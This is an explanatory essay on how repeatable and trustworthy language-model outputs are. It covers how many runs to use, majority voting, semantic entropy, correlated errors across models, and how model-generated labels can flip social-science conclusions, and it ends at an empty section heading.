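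Cosine similarity usually handles paraphrases better. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, had DeepSeek answer 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. Average similarity was 0.75 for questions asking for a description and 0.55 for those asking for an explanation. Siebers and Frantz caution that the score captures only overlap in topic, not correctness. A low score is a reason to read the answers, though they may disagree even when the score is high.

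### How many runs are enough?

If a fraction p of n runs give a certain answer, Wilson's formula gives a confidence interval for how often the model would give it in the long run:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when all runs agree, because it gives an interval of zero width.

| Number of runs | If 80% give the answer | If all give the answer |
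|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% to 96% | 57% to 100% |
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 96% to 100% |

Five identical answers are compatible with a model that would answer differently in four runs out of ten. Ten runs can expose a very unstable answer, but they can't distinguish a model that is right 75% of the time from one that is right 90%.

To estimate an average score, a researcher needs (1.96 × s/h)² runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs and h is the half-width the researcher will accept for the 95% confidence interval. The lender from the earlier example, whose scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, would need 35 runs for a half-width of 5 points and 96 for a half-width of 3.

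*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) concludes that about 50 runs are enough. The researchers had a model rate one image 5,000 times, drew subsets of different sizes, and found that the averages hardly became steadier beyond about 50 ratings. But the error of any average falls quickly at first and then slowly, so this levelling off doesn't show that the remaining error is small enough. The formula is a better guide than a fixed number of runs.

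Finding a model's rare responses takes more runs than estimating its average. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the average originality of a model's ideas settled quickly, and recommended at least 50 runs to capture the full spread and the best 1% of responses. Fifty runs seem too few to capture the best 1%, since they have only a 39% chance of including even one such response.

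Measuring a model's average score over a whole test takes fewer runs, because much of the noise cancels out between questions. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), the typical 95% interval for a model's score was about 5 points wide after three runs, 3.2 after ten and 1.9 after thirty. These intervals show how much the score would change if the model took the same test again. They don't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

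The choice of problems often adds more uncertainty to a model's score than variation between runs does. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Even an unlimited number of runs would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and repeated runs would narrow the interval more at settings that produce more variation.

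Treating five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results also gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. For performance on the same 99 problems, the interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation counted stable differences in difficulty between problems as noise. Hosseini and colleagues avoid a similar error by comparing the averages of their model configurations instead of counting ten near-identical answers as ten observations.

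Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times, which is enough to estimate how much of the variance comes from differences between runs, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. More runs make sense if new problems are expensive. On their data, the best number of runs per problem was about 0.53 × √(cost of a problem / cost of a run). If writing and checking a problem costs 100 times as much as a run, the formula gives about five runs.

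### Three published protocols

Reiter and colleagues measured labels and percentages, but a doctor who uses a model reads a whole response. Shyr and colleagues developed a framework with four scores for whole responses. They tested it on 518 medical exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease, using five prompts that called for different styles of diagnostic reasoning. Running each combination 100 times on each of three models produced 912,000 responses.

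Semantic repeatability is the average cosine similarity between the vectors for all pairs of runs, rescaled so that 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they point in opposite directions. Semantic reproducibility compares prompts by averaging the vectors for each prompt's 100 runs and then measuring the similarity between those averages. Averaging first is sensible because it removes most of the run-to-run noise and leaves the persistent differences between prompts.

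The other two scores use the model's token probabilities. Internal repeatability is high when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step. Internal reproducibility is high when the probability is about equally concentrated under all five prompts. This score compares only the amount of uncertainty, so a model that was sure of meningitis under one prompt and equally sure of migraine under another could get a perfect score.

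The semantic scores have a weakness too. Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest of the three models, had the highest semantic reproducibility. Shyr and colleagues suggest that small models may be less sensitive to the details of a prompt. The model may instead have written similar, generic text whatever the prompt. A hospital that uses the framework should also extract the diagnosis from each response and count how often the diagnosis changes.

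Camuffo and colleagues propose a protocol for researchers who use models to label text. The researcher first defines each category with concrete examples, then chooses the number of paraphrased prompts, runs per prompt and models. For a single label, the minimum is three prompts, ten runs per prompt and one model, but the protocol recommends three to five prompts, 20 runs and two models. The researcher takes a majority vote over the runs of each prompt, then combines the results across prompts for each model, and finally across models. If kappa between models is below 0.6, the researcher should combine them with statistical methods that give more weight to more reliable models. The protocol also has researchers keep a fixed set of texts and label it again whenever the model version changes.

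The recommended numbers come to 120 to 200 responses per text, or at least 360,000 for 3,000 tweets. Collecting that many seems a poor use of money when most of the variance lies between designs, as Reiter and colleagues found. Three runs of 20 prompts would cost as much as 20 runs of three prompts and would usually give a more stable percentage. Many runs of one prompt are worthwhile mainly when the label of each text matters and the model often labels the same text differently from run to run.

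In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (November 2026) proposed a Monte Carlo protocol, which estimates a model's behaviour from many random trials. They put each question to a model 100 times under one configuration and scored every response for completeness, correctness and whether its code ran. Instability is the standard deviation of the total score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On some data science tasks, such as moderately difficult charts, GPT-4o's instability was 0.99 or more, which means that complete successes and complete failures were about equally common.

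Ni and colleagues treat values above 0.3 as significant, which is a strict threshold. If 1 is the largest possible standard deviation, a question would exceed the threshold even if the model failed it completely in only 3% of runs and answered it perfectly in the rest.

The protocol also includes detailed criteria for each type of task, which reveal failures that a measure of instability would miss. When the researchers asked for a chart of students' course ratings, the model chose a suitable type of chart in 76% of runs and interpreted it correctly in 68%. It never scaled the axes properly, so its instability on that criterion was zero.

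From March to June 2025, Ni and colleagues tested the protocol on 41 questions and four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o. They don't claim that newer models are equally unstable. Because all 100 runs use the same prompt, the results show how repeatable the answers are, but not how sensitive they are to prompt design. Running each of ten wordings ten times would take the same number of runs and measure both.

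## Does an answer become more trustworthy when the model repeats it?

It is often reasonable to trust an answer more when a model gives it ten times in a row, because answers that stay the same are usually right more often than answers that change. How much more often depends on the model and the questions.

### What a split vote proves

Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, and a share m of the runs give the modal answer. The right answer can't be more common than the modal one, so at most a share m of the runs are right:

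share of wrong runs ≥ 1 − m

If ten runs split 7 to 3 between two conflicting answers, at least three of the runs are wrong. Seven are wrong if the minority answer is correct, and all ten are wrong if neither answer is.

When all the runs agree, m is 1 and the minimum is zero, but there is still no maximum. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 equivalent wordings for each person. Falcon-7B, a small model, gave the same date under all 32 wordings for 20 people, but only one of those dates was right.

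### When a majority vote helps

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, a method in which a model reasons through a question several times and the user takes the most common final answer. With 40 runs, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

For a yes-or-no question that a model gets right with probability p, the chance that a majority of n independent runs is right (for odd n) is

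Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With nine runs, a 70% chance of being right becomes about 90%, but a 40% chance becomes about 27%. More runs push these figures towards 100% and 0%.

If there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. A right answer that appears in 30% of runs will win a large vote if seven wrong answers appear in 10% each, but it will lose if one wrong answer appears in 40%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also states that accuracy keeps improving with more runs, but this is true only for questions where the right answer is already the most likely one.

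A model's average accuracy doesn't show how much a majority vote over repeated runs will help. A model with a 70% chance of getting each yes-or-no question right on each run would reach 90% with nine runs. One that is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest would stay at 70%.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small models 64 times on each of the 198 very difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single run, voting (taking the most common answer) lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen 2.5 7B and 66% for Llama 3 8B. Yet average accuracy rose from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama. Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average because the losses can be smaller than the gains. If the right answer appears in only 10% of runs, voting can lower the chance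 of getting it by at most 10 percentage points, but if it is the most common answer at 40%, voting can raise the chance by up to 60.

### How much voting helps newer models

Voting across repeated answers corrects fewer errors in newer models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test to six large reasoning models, five times each. All five runs agreed on 89% to 95% of the questions, and voting raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points over the first run.

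GPT-5 gained the most from voting, rising from 97.3% on the first of the five runs to 99.0%. Ku calls such gains negligible, although this one removed 18 of 28 errors. But GPT-5 scored 98.8% in a separate single-run test of the same questions, so the first of the five runs may have been unusually poor. The voted scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were all within 0.2 points of their scores in that separate test.

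*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains from voting over repeated runs level off early on modern models, and that accuracy sometimes falls with many runs. It suggests that extra runs add noise to problems the model had already solved. Accuracy could also fall on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong, because a larger vote picks that answer more reliably.

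Reasoning also makes a model's mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On one set of maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning. It rose in all ten such comparisons. That makes wrong answers harder to outvote, but reasoning also left far fewer questions on which most runs were wrong. Across eight models, a vote over eight runs removed about a quarter of the errors on those maths problems, both for models that reasoned and for models that didn't.

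Giving more weight to answers that seem more confident didn't help. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test, and none was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

### Are repeated answers more often right?

A single model's consistent answers are usually more trustworthy than its inconsistent ones. The next table gives results from the ten-run experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues, who counted an answer as consistent if the model gave it in at least nine runs.

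| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Questions answered consistently | Right when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 49% | 74% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 47% | 34% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to follow instructions | 0.3 | 65% | 79% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to follow instructions | 1.0 | 62% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 81% | 98% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 81% | 94% | 83% |

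Consistency is most informative in models that often change their answers. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama 3 8B answers only half the questions consistently, but 86% of those answers are right. Llama 3.3 70B is consistent on nearly everything, so its consistent answers are hardly more accurate than its answers overall.

Agreement across different wordings of a question can be a stronger sign that the answer is right. In the birth-date experiment, GPT-4 was right 54% of the time overall, but 91% when all 32 wordings produced the same date. There are thousands of possible wrong dates, so 32 guesses would rarely match by luck. The models were also more consistent about famous people, probably because their training data mentioned those dates more often.

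*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a much weaker link between agreement and correctness on harder questions. Participants in a graduate course ran three models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

Accepting GPT-4.1's most common answer only when at least 80% of runs agreed would have barely reduced its error rate on the GPQA questions, from 52% to 48%. It would have helped more with GPT-4.1 mini prompted to reason step by step, reducing the error rate from 42% to 28%. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record exact model versions, but Ding found the same high agreement and low accuracy in a smaller test that did record the versions.

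Newer models may have the same problem. In a check on 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave more consistent answers than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance.

Althoubi's results are more encouraging. When a question that a Qwen3 model got right was compared with one it got wrong, the model's repeated answers agreed more on the one it got right in 81% to 96% of cases. The experiment mixed easier and harder problems, which makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart than in a test where every problem is hard.

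Some agreement between runs comes from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions. A model that favours option C can pick it in 50 runs out of 50 for that reason alone. Shuffling the options between runs requires no additional queries and exposes this bias, because the model's answers then differ in content.

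### Flagging doubtful answers with semantic entropy

A vote needs answers that software can match exactly, such as letters or numbers. For free text, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare the meanings of the answers. Software puts two answers in the same group if each follows logically from the other. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into group k, then, as *HalluScan* (2026) writes it,

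semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, even if the model phrases them differently. A 7–3 split between two meanings gives 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30. High entropy is a reason to doubt the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that the model produces arbitrarily and that tend to change from run to run. *HalluScan* also treats low entropy as a sign that the answer has a factual basis. That doesn't follow, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

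Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four models. When they compared right answers with errors that varied between runs, the right answer had the lower entropy in 82% to 92% of pairs. For self-consistent errors, which the model repeats every time, the figure was 36% to 54%, where 50% is chance. The method fails on these errors almost by definition, because if every run gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero and no right answer can score lower. How well it works in practice depends on what share of a model's errors are self-consistent.

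Results on newer tests vary widely. *BEACON* (2026) reports 60% for semantic entropy and 82% for its own detector, which combines 31 signals, but this comparison is not neutral because it comes from the developers of a rival method. Althoubi calculated entropy from exact final answers to maths and multiple-choice questions, which don't need to be grouped by meaning, and got 83% to 88% across eight models. The difference may come partly from the questions, since grouping free text by meaning adds errors.

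### Why a steadier model can make more mistakes

The steadier of two models can be the less accurate one, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

| | Same answer in every run | Right on those | Right on the others | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 72 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 75 |
| Model B | 60 | 57 (95%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 85 |

For either model, an answer is more likely to be correct if the model repeats it. But model A repeats its answers more often than model B and also gets more questions wrong.

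The link that Mancoridis and Hitzig found in June 2026 between consistency and medical mistakes also comes from comparing ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their consistency score combines 12 tests of whether a model's judgement of its own output matches what it was asked to produce. It doesn't measure whether the model gives the same answer each time it is run.

The link between consistency and reproducing mistakes remained after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, an increase of 0.1 was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. That would raise a rate of 30% to about 32%.

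Within a single model, greater consistency on a medical concept did not significantly predict more mistakes on that concept. Some other difference between the ten models, such as leniency, could therefore explain the link between consistency and mistakes. A model that approves almost anything would pass many of the consistency tests, and might also accept advice with a missing safety warning. The link became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out a test of whether models approve a right answer with an incomplete justification. A hospital shouldn't choose a model for its consistency score, but these results are no reason to distrust an answer because the model repeats it.

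### Where averaging stops helping

For numerical answers, such as forecasts or prices, users usually take an average instead of a vote. Over many questions, the error of an average of n runs of one configuration has

variance = persistent variance + run variance / n

Persistent variance comes from the error that all runs on a question share. Suppose the lender's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, and their long-run averages differ from the correct scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The typical error of a single run is then √(10² + 15²), or about 18 points. Averaging 25 runs reduces it to 10.4 points, but no number of runs can bring it below 10.

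*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how much of the models' error persists when they repeat an answer. It used 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. For the typical model, persistent error made up 91% of the variance, and averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had scattered evenly around the right values, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

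The runs were independent of each other, as the averaging argument requires, but they scattered around the wrong value. Once the researchers subtracted the error shared by all runs on a question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated.

If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 of them were worth 1.1 independent answers. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, and 30 were worth about 1.7.

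Discussion between copies of a model made their answers agree more closely but did little to make them more accurate. Over three rounds in which the copies saw each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of their estimates fell by 93%, but the persistent error was almost unchanged.

The models were small and had reasoning turned off, and the questions were very hard. Most answers were wrong by more than a factor of three. Persistent error may be a smaller share of total error for stronger models and easier questions.

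### Varying the wording, the model and the perspective

Changing the wording removes some error that repeating one prompt leaves in place. With k wordings and n runs of each, the formula becomes

variance = shared variance + wording variance / k + run variance / (k × n)

In the lender's case, suppose that 64 of the persistent variance of 100 depends on the wording and the other 36 is common to all wordings. Running one prompt 25 times leaves a typical error of 10.4 points. Using five wordings with five runs each reduces it to 7.6, and using 25 wordings with one run each to 6.9, at about the same cost. Varying the wording lowers the minimum typical error from 10 points to 6.

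Using several models can reduce the shared error further, but only to the extent that their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on two collections of tests. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection and 42% on the other, where random choice would produce 13%. More accurate models also made more similar errors.

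In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper is too generous in presenting this as evidence that the models collectively know the answers, because if the questions had four options, 15 random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

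Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B repeated an error in every run. This figure is lower partly because it includes questions that Llama got right, whereas the other comparisons cover only cases where both models were wrong. A second model can therefore catch many repeated errors, but its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent expert's.

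A mixture of models is most useful when nobody knows which one is best. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's own answers. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested was significantly better than repeated answers from its most accurate model.

Some users also vary the perspective, for example by asking a model to answer as an economist, an engineer and a sceptic. "Opinion fuzzing" means sampling across prompts, models and perspectives together, then studying the whole spread of answers. This can show that a forecast depends heavily on one phrase in the prompt, or that a single model accounts for all the extreme answers. Detecting an error that every model shares requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

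Averaging answers across perspectives also takes more care than averaging across wordings, because the answers from a simulated investor and a simulated activist can differ without either being wrong. Their average depends on how many of each the user chose to simulate.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers could also reward a model during training for giving the same average answer to equivalent questions. This is appealing because nobody has to know the right answer. Caspar Oesterheld proposes it for philosophical questions, where experts often agree that two questions are equivalent but disagree about the answer.

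In a preliminary experiment, he tested whether more consistent models are also more competent. Models rated critiques of arguments and 398 reworded versions of those critiques. He divided the differences between a model's ratings of equivalent critiques by the overall variation in its ratings, because otherwise a model that gave everything the same rating would look perfectly consistent.

Across 32 models, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.38 with errors in ranking the critiques, or 0.19 with one outlier included. Across 116 combinations of prompt and temperature for GPT-5 Nano, the correlation was 0.24, and for an older Claude model it was close to zero. The GPT-5 Nano result is more relevant because choosing the most consistent prompt is a crude form of training. It suggests that rewarding consistency might help a little, but Oesterheld did not train any models.

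This kind of training could reduce design sensitivity, but it can't identify the right answer. If the right score for the lender's applicant is 50, the model gets the same reward for answering 90 under both wordings as for answering 50 under both. Similarly, adjusting forecasts to make them coherent did not reliably make them more accurate. A model that learned to repeat its mistakes under every wording would also be harder to check, because those mistakes would no longer make its answers differ.

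## What happens to research findings when a model labels the data?

Researchers usually label texts to test something else. They might ask a model which political speeches are hostile and then compare two parties. The number of wrong labels matters less to them than whether the errors change the comparison.

### From a wrong label to a wrong conclusion

Suppose a model detects a share s of the hostile speeches and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If a share p of a party's speeches is hostile, then

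reported share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

When s and f are the same for both parties, the reported difference between them is the true difference multiplied by (s − f). If the model detects 90% of hostile speeches and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, true shares of 30% and 40% become 34% and 42%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, which makes it easier to miss. But if the true shares are equal, the reported shares will be equal too, apart from chance.

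Errors that depend on the party can do much more harm. Suppose each party gave 1,000 speeches, 300 of them hostile, and the model labels 90% of each party's speeches correctly. The model tends to miss the sarcasm that Party A's politicians favour, and to mistake the blunt language that Party B's politicians use for hostility.

| | Hostile speeches | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
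| Party A | 300 | 70 | 30 | 260 |
| Party B | 300 | 30 | 70 | 340 |

Party B now looks 8 points more hostile, although the parties are equally hostile. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the result is highly significant, and more speeches would make it look more certain. The same errors could also hide or reverse a real difference. If Party A had given 380 hostile speeches, the model would label 340 speeches from each party as hostile. If Party A had given 340, the model would label 300 of its speeches and 340 of Party B's as hostile.

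*Benchmark Illusion*, a 2026 paper by Yang and Wang, shows that more accurate labels can give a worse estimate. They simulated 10,000 patients and a drug that multiplies the odds of a side effect by 2.7, then added three kinds of labelling error. The last column converts their estimates into odds.

| Accuracy | Errors | Estimated effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | Any label flips with a probability of 15% | × 1.9 |
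| 93.6% | Misses 25% of side effects with the drug, 1% without it | × 1.4 |
| 93.8% | Misses 3% of side effects with the drug, 30% without it | × 4.2 |

Some systematic errors don't distort comparisons. If a grader takes two points off every essay, the average is wrong, but the difference between two classes is still correct. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes a simulation in which systematic error leaves a regression slope almost unchanged, and notes that random error typically weakens estimated relationships. A researcher therefore needs to know whether the errors are related to the variables in the analysis, which an overall accuracy figure can't show.

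### Two published studies with new labels

Yang and Wang also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight models, all at temperature zero. The first study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American pupils, whose essays human raters had scored. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44 on social studies writing. With the models' scores, the effect was always significant but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. GPT-OSS-120B's scores correlated best with the human scores, at 0.73, but Gemma 3 27B came closest to the original effect, even though its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.65.

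The second study found that Russian state television credited officials with good economic news more often than it blamed them for bad news. Labels from some models reproduced this result, but labels from two of the eight, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, produced the opposite result. Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B, whose estimates had opposite signs, disagreed on half of the news items. With so much disagreement, the models probably applied different definitions of "attributed to Russian officials". Researchers could have discovered this by reading a few dozen of the disputed items before running any regression.

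### How often do conclusions change?

The largest test of this problem is *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In the study, 18 models produced 13 million labels for 37 tasks from 21 social science datasets, using five to seven prompts per task at temperature zero.

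They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran one regression with the human labels and one with the labels from each configuration. They counted a conclusion based on the model's labels as wrong if those labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none (a false positive), showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed one in the opposite direction.

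| Labels from | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random choice | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

People often summarise these results as wrong conclusions for 31% of hypotheses with the best models and half with the smallest. Each figure averages the false-positive rate among hypotheses with no effect and the combined rate of missed and reversed effects among the rest. With GPT-4o's labels, a field that tested only real effects would get 36% of its conclusions wrong, compared with 26% for a field that tested only non-existent effects.

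The false-positive column is the most worrying. Random labels rarely produce a false positive, because their errors are unrelated to the groups being compared. The models produced three to four times as many false positives as random labels did, which suggests that their errors often differ between groups. The largest models missed far fewer effects than the smallest, but produced nearly as many false positives.

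Even when a model's labels led to a significant effect in the right direction, the size of the effect was off by 41% on average for GPT-4o and 77% for Llama 3.2 1B. The risk also varied greatly by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks involving ideology or the framing of an issue. High accuracy helped but was no guarantee. In one task, some labels had an F1 score of 93% and still gave a risk of 50%. (An F1 score combines how many cases a model finds with how many of its positive labels are right.)

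### Close calls and prompt choice

Wrong conclusions were most common when the p-value from the human labels was near 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The false-positive rate in these cases reached almost 70%, partly because of the threshold itself. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's give 0.04, the study counts a false positive even though the two results are nearly the same.

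To see how often wrong conclusions might come from borderline results, Baumann and colleagues tested whether the estimate based on the model's labels differed significantly from the one based on human labels. It did in 58% to 66% of wrong conclusions, depending on the model. In the rest, the model's labels may only have moved a borderline result across the threshold for statistical significance. That still matters if a researcher publishes the result as a discovery, but it is much less serious than reversing a strong effect.

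They also estimated what predicts a wrong conclusion. All the factors they tested together explained only 15% of the total variation. Of that explained variation, 57% came from whether the human labels showed a significant difference, 21% from the task, 10% from the distance to the significance threshold and 8% from the accuracy of the model's labels. Prompt style contributed less than 1%.

Prompt wording still matters. In the same data, the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 percentage points in F1 score on average. The prompt figure covers only two features, whether the prompt included examples and whether it was long or short. It also leaves out any effect that works through accuracy, which the analysis counts separately.

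Liu compared 20 equivalent prompts on two older models at temperature zero to measure the effect of wording. When the task was to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person or a number, GPT-4o mini was 81% accurate when the prompt told it to "examine the meaning of the question" and 55% accurate when the prompt began "If someone asks the following question". Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 39% to 76%, depending on the prompt.

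Liu calls this task interpretive and found that the fact-based task, rating political claims, gave more consistent labels. But the scoring for that comparison gave partial credit for near misses. When Liu counted only identical labels, pairs of prompts agreed on 46% to 71% of the political claims, so fact-based labels may be no safer than interpretive ones.

Majority voting over several prompts made the question labels much steadier. Labels from two single prompts to GPT-4o mini agreed about 71% of the time, while votes over ten prompts agreed 95%. Some of that increase may be artificial, because two random sets of ten prompts from a pool of 20 share five on average. Voting also raised accuracy by about 9%.

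### Choosing the labels that give the desired result

The risks in the table apply to researchers who pick a reasonable configuration and accept the result. A dishonest researcher could try many configurations and publish only the one that gives the desired result. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one of their configurations gave a false positive. Where there was an effect, at least one configuration missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

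These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. With 18 models and at least five prompts, a researcher could have 90 or more chances per hypothesis, including some with very weak models that a reviewer might question. With only the seven best models, a false positive was available for 69.7% of hypotheses. Even if every configuration had a false-positive rate of 5%, 35 independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one false positive. Real configurations are not independent, because they label the same texts, but the calculation shows why readers need to know how many configurations a researcher tried.

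Trying many configurations is also cheap. Baumann and colleagues spent about $520 to label about 145,000 texts with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using several prompts and asking for confidence scores. To get a different answer from human coders, a researcher would have to recruit and pay a new team. Selecting among prompts leaves no trace, since the published configuration can look reasonable.

Honest researchers can make the same mistake without noticing if they rewrite the prompt after a surprising result but not after an expected one. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using models to label social science data. They found that 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, and that more than half of those did not address how to validate the labels.

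### Do human labels solve the problem?

The study also tested 21 remedies, all of which use a sample of human labels. Some use only those labels, some add the model's labels, and some add the model's labels with a statistical correction for its errors. The remedies also differ in how the researcher picks the texts for people to label and, if they use a model, in how the researcher chooses it.

Mixing human and model labels without correction left false-positive rates at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no model reduced the rate to about 10%, and one of the two correction methods reached the intended 5% with the same number of human labels. However, the corrections raised the rate of missed and reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing the labels. How the researcher picked the texts made little difference, and choosing the most accurate model on the human sample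 reduced the overall risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

A small sample avoids false positives partly because it rarely detects any difference. Suppose 30% of one party's speeches and 40% of the other's are hostile. With 50 perfectly labelled speeches from each party, a test at the 5% level will miss the difference about 82% of the time. With 500 from each, that falls to about 9%. In the study, 1,000 human labels used alone gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower than any method that used a model.

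That comparison favours human labels more than many real projects would. Baumann and colleagues judged each method against a regression on the human labels for the whole dataset, and the human-labelled sample could make up as much as 70% of that dataset. When people have already labelled 1,000 of 1,800 texts, a model's labels add little information. A researcher with 1,000 human labels and a million unlabelled texts could gain much more from a corrected estimate.

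### Are the human labels right?

Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In a reply on his blog, *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card finds the main results convincing but objects that a strong model may sometimes be more reliable than the crowd workers or students who supplied the labels. If so, an effect that the model seemed to miss might never have existed.

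The human labels also look more reliable in the study than they would in practice, because the researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed. The remaining texts are easier to label, so the real risk could be higher. The removal also weakens the finding that models are just as risky on tasks where people agree, because afterward most of the tasks with a known agreement score had a perfect score.

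Card's other main objection concerns the hypotheses. About half came from the original metadata, such as an author's party or sex. The researchers generated the rest automatically, for example by comparing texts that contain a given word with texts that don't. The word itself can influence the model's label, so these comparisons may produce more errors than the comparisons researchers usually care about. Card would have liked separate results for texts split into two groups at random, where any difference must be due to chance. But even badly biased labels would give a false positive in only about 5% of random splits, because the bias can't be related to the groups. Random splits would be more useful for measuring how often someone who tries many configurations can find a false positive.

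Even if all these objections are correct, there is still evidence that results depend on the configuration. If two sets of labels for the same texts give significant effects in opposite directions, at least one of those effects is wrong, whatever the human labels show.

The exact rates may not apply to newer models. GPT-4o and the Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma models in the study are far behind the leading models of late 2026, which probably miss fewer effects. Whether the newer models also produce fewer false positives is less clear, since larger models in the study produced barely fewer than smaller ones. The choice of model still matters. Using three datasets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) report in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that the choice of measurement can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient.

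### When the model is the grader

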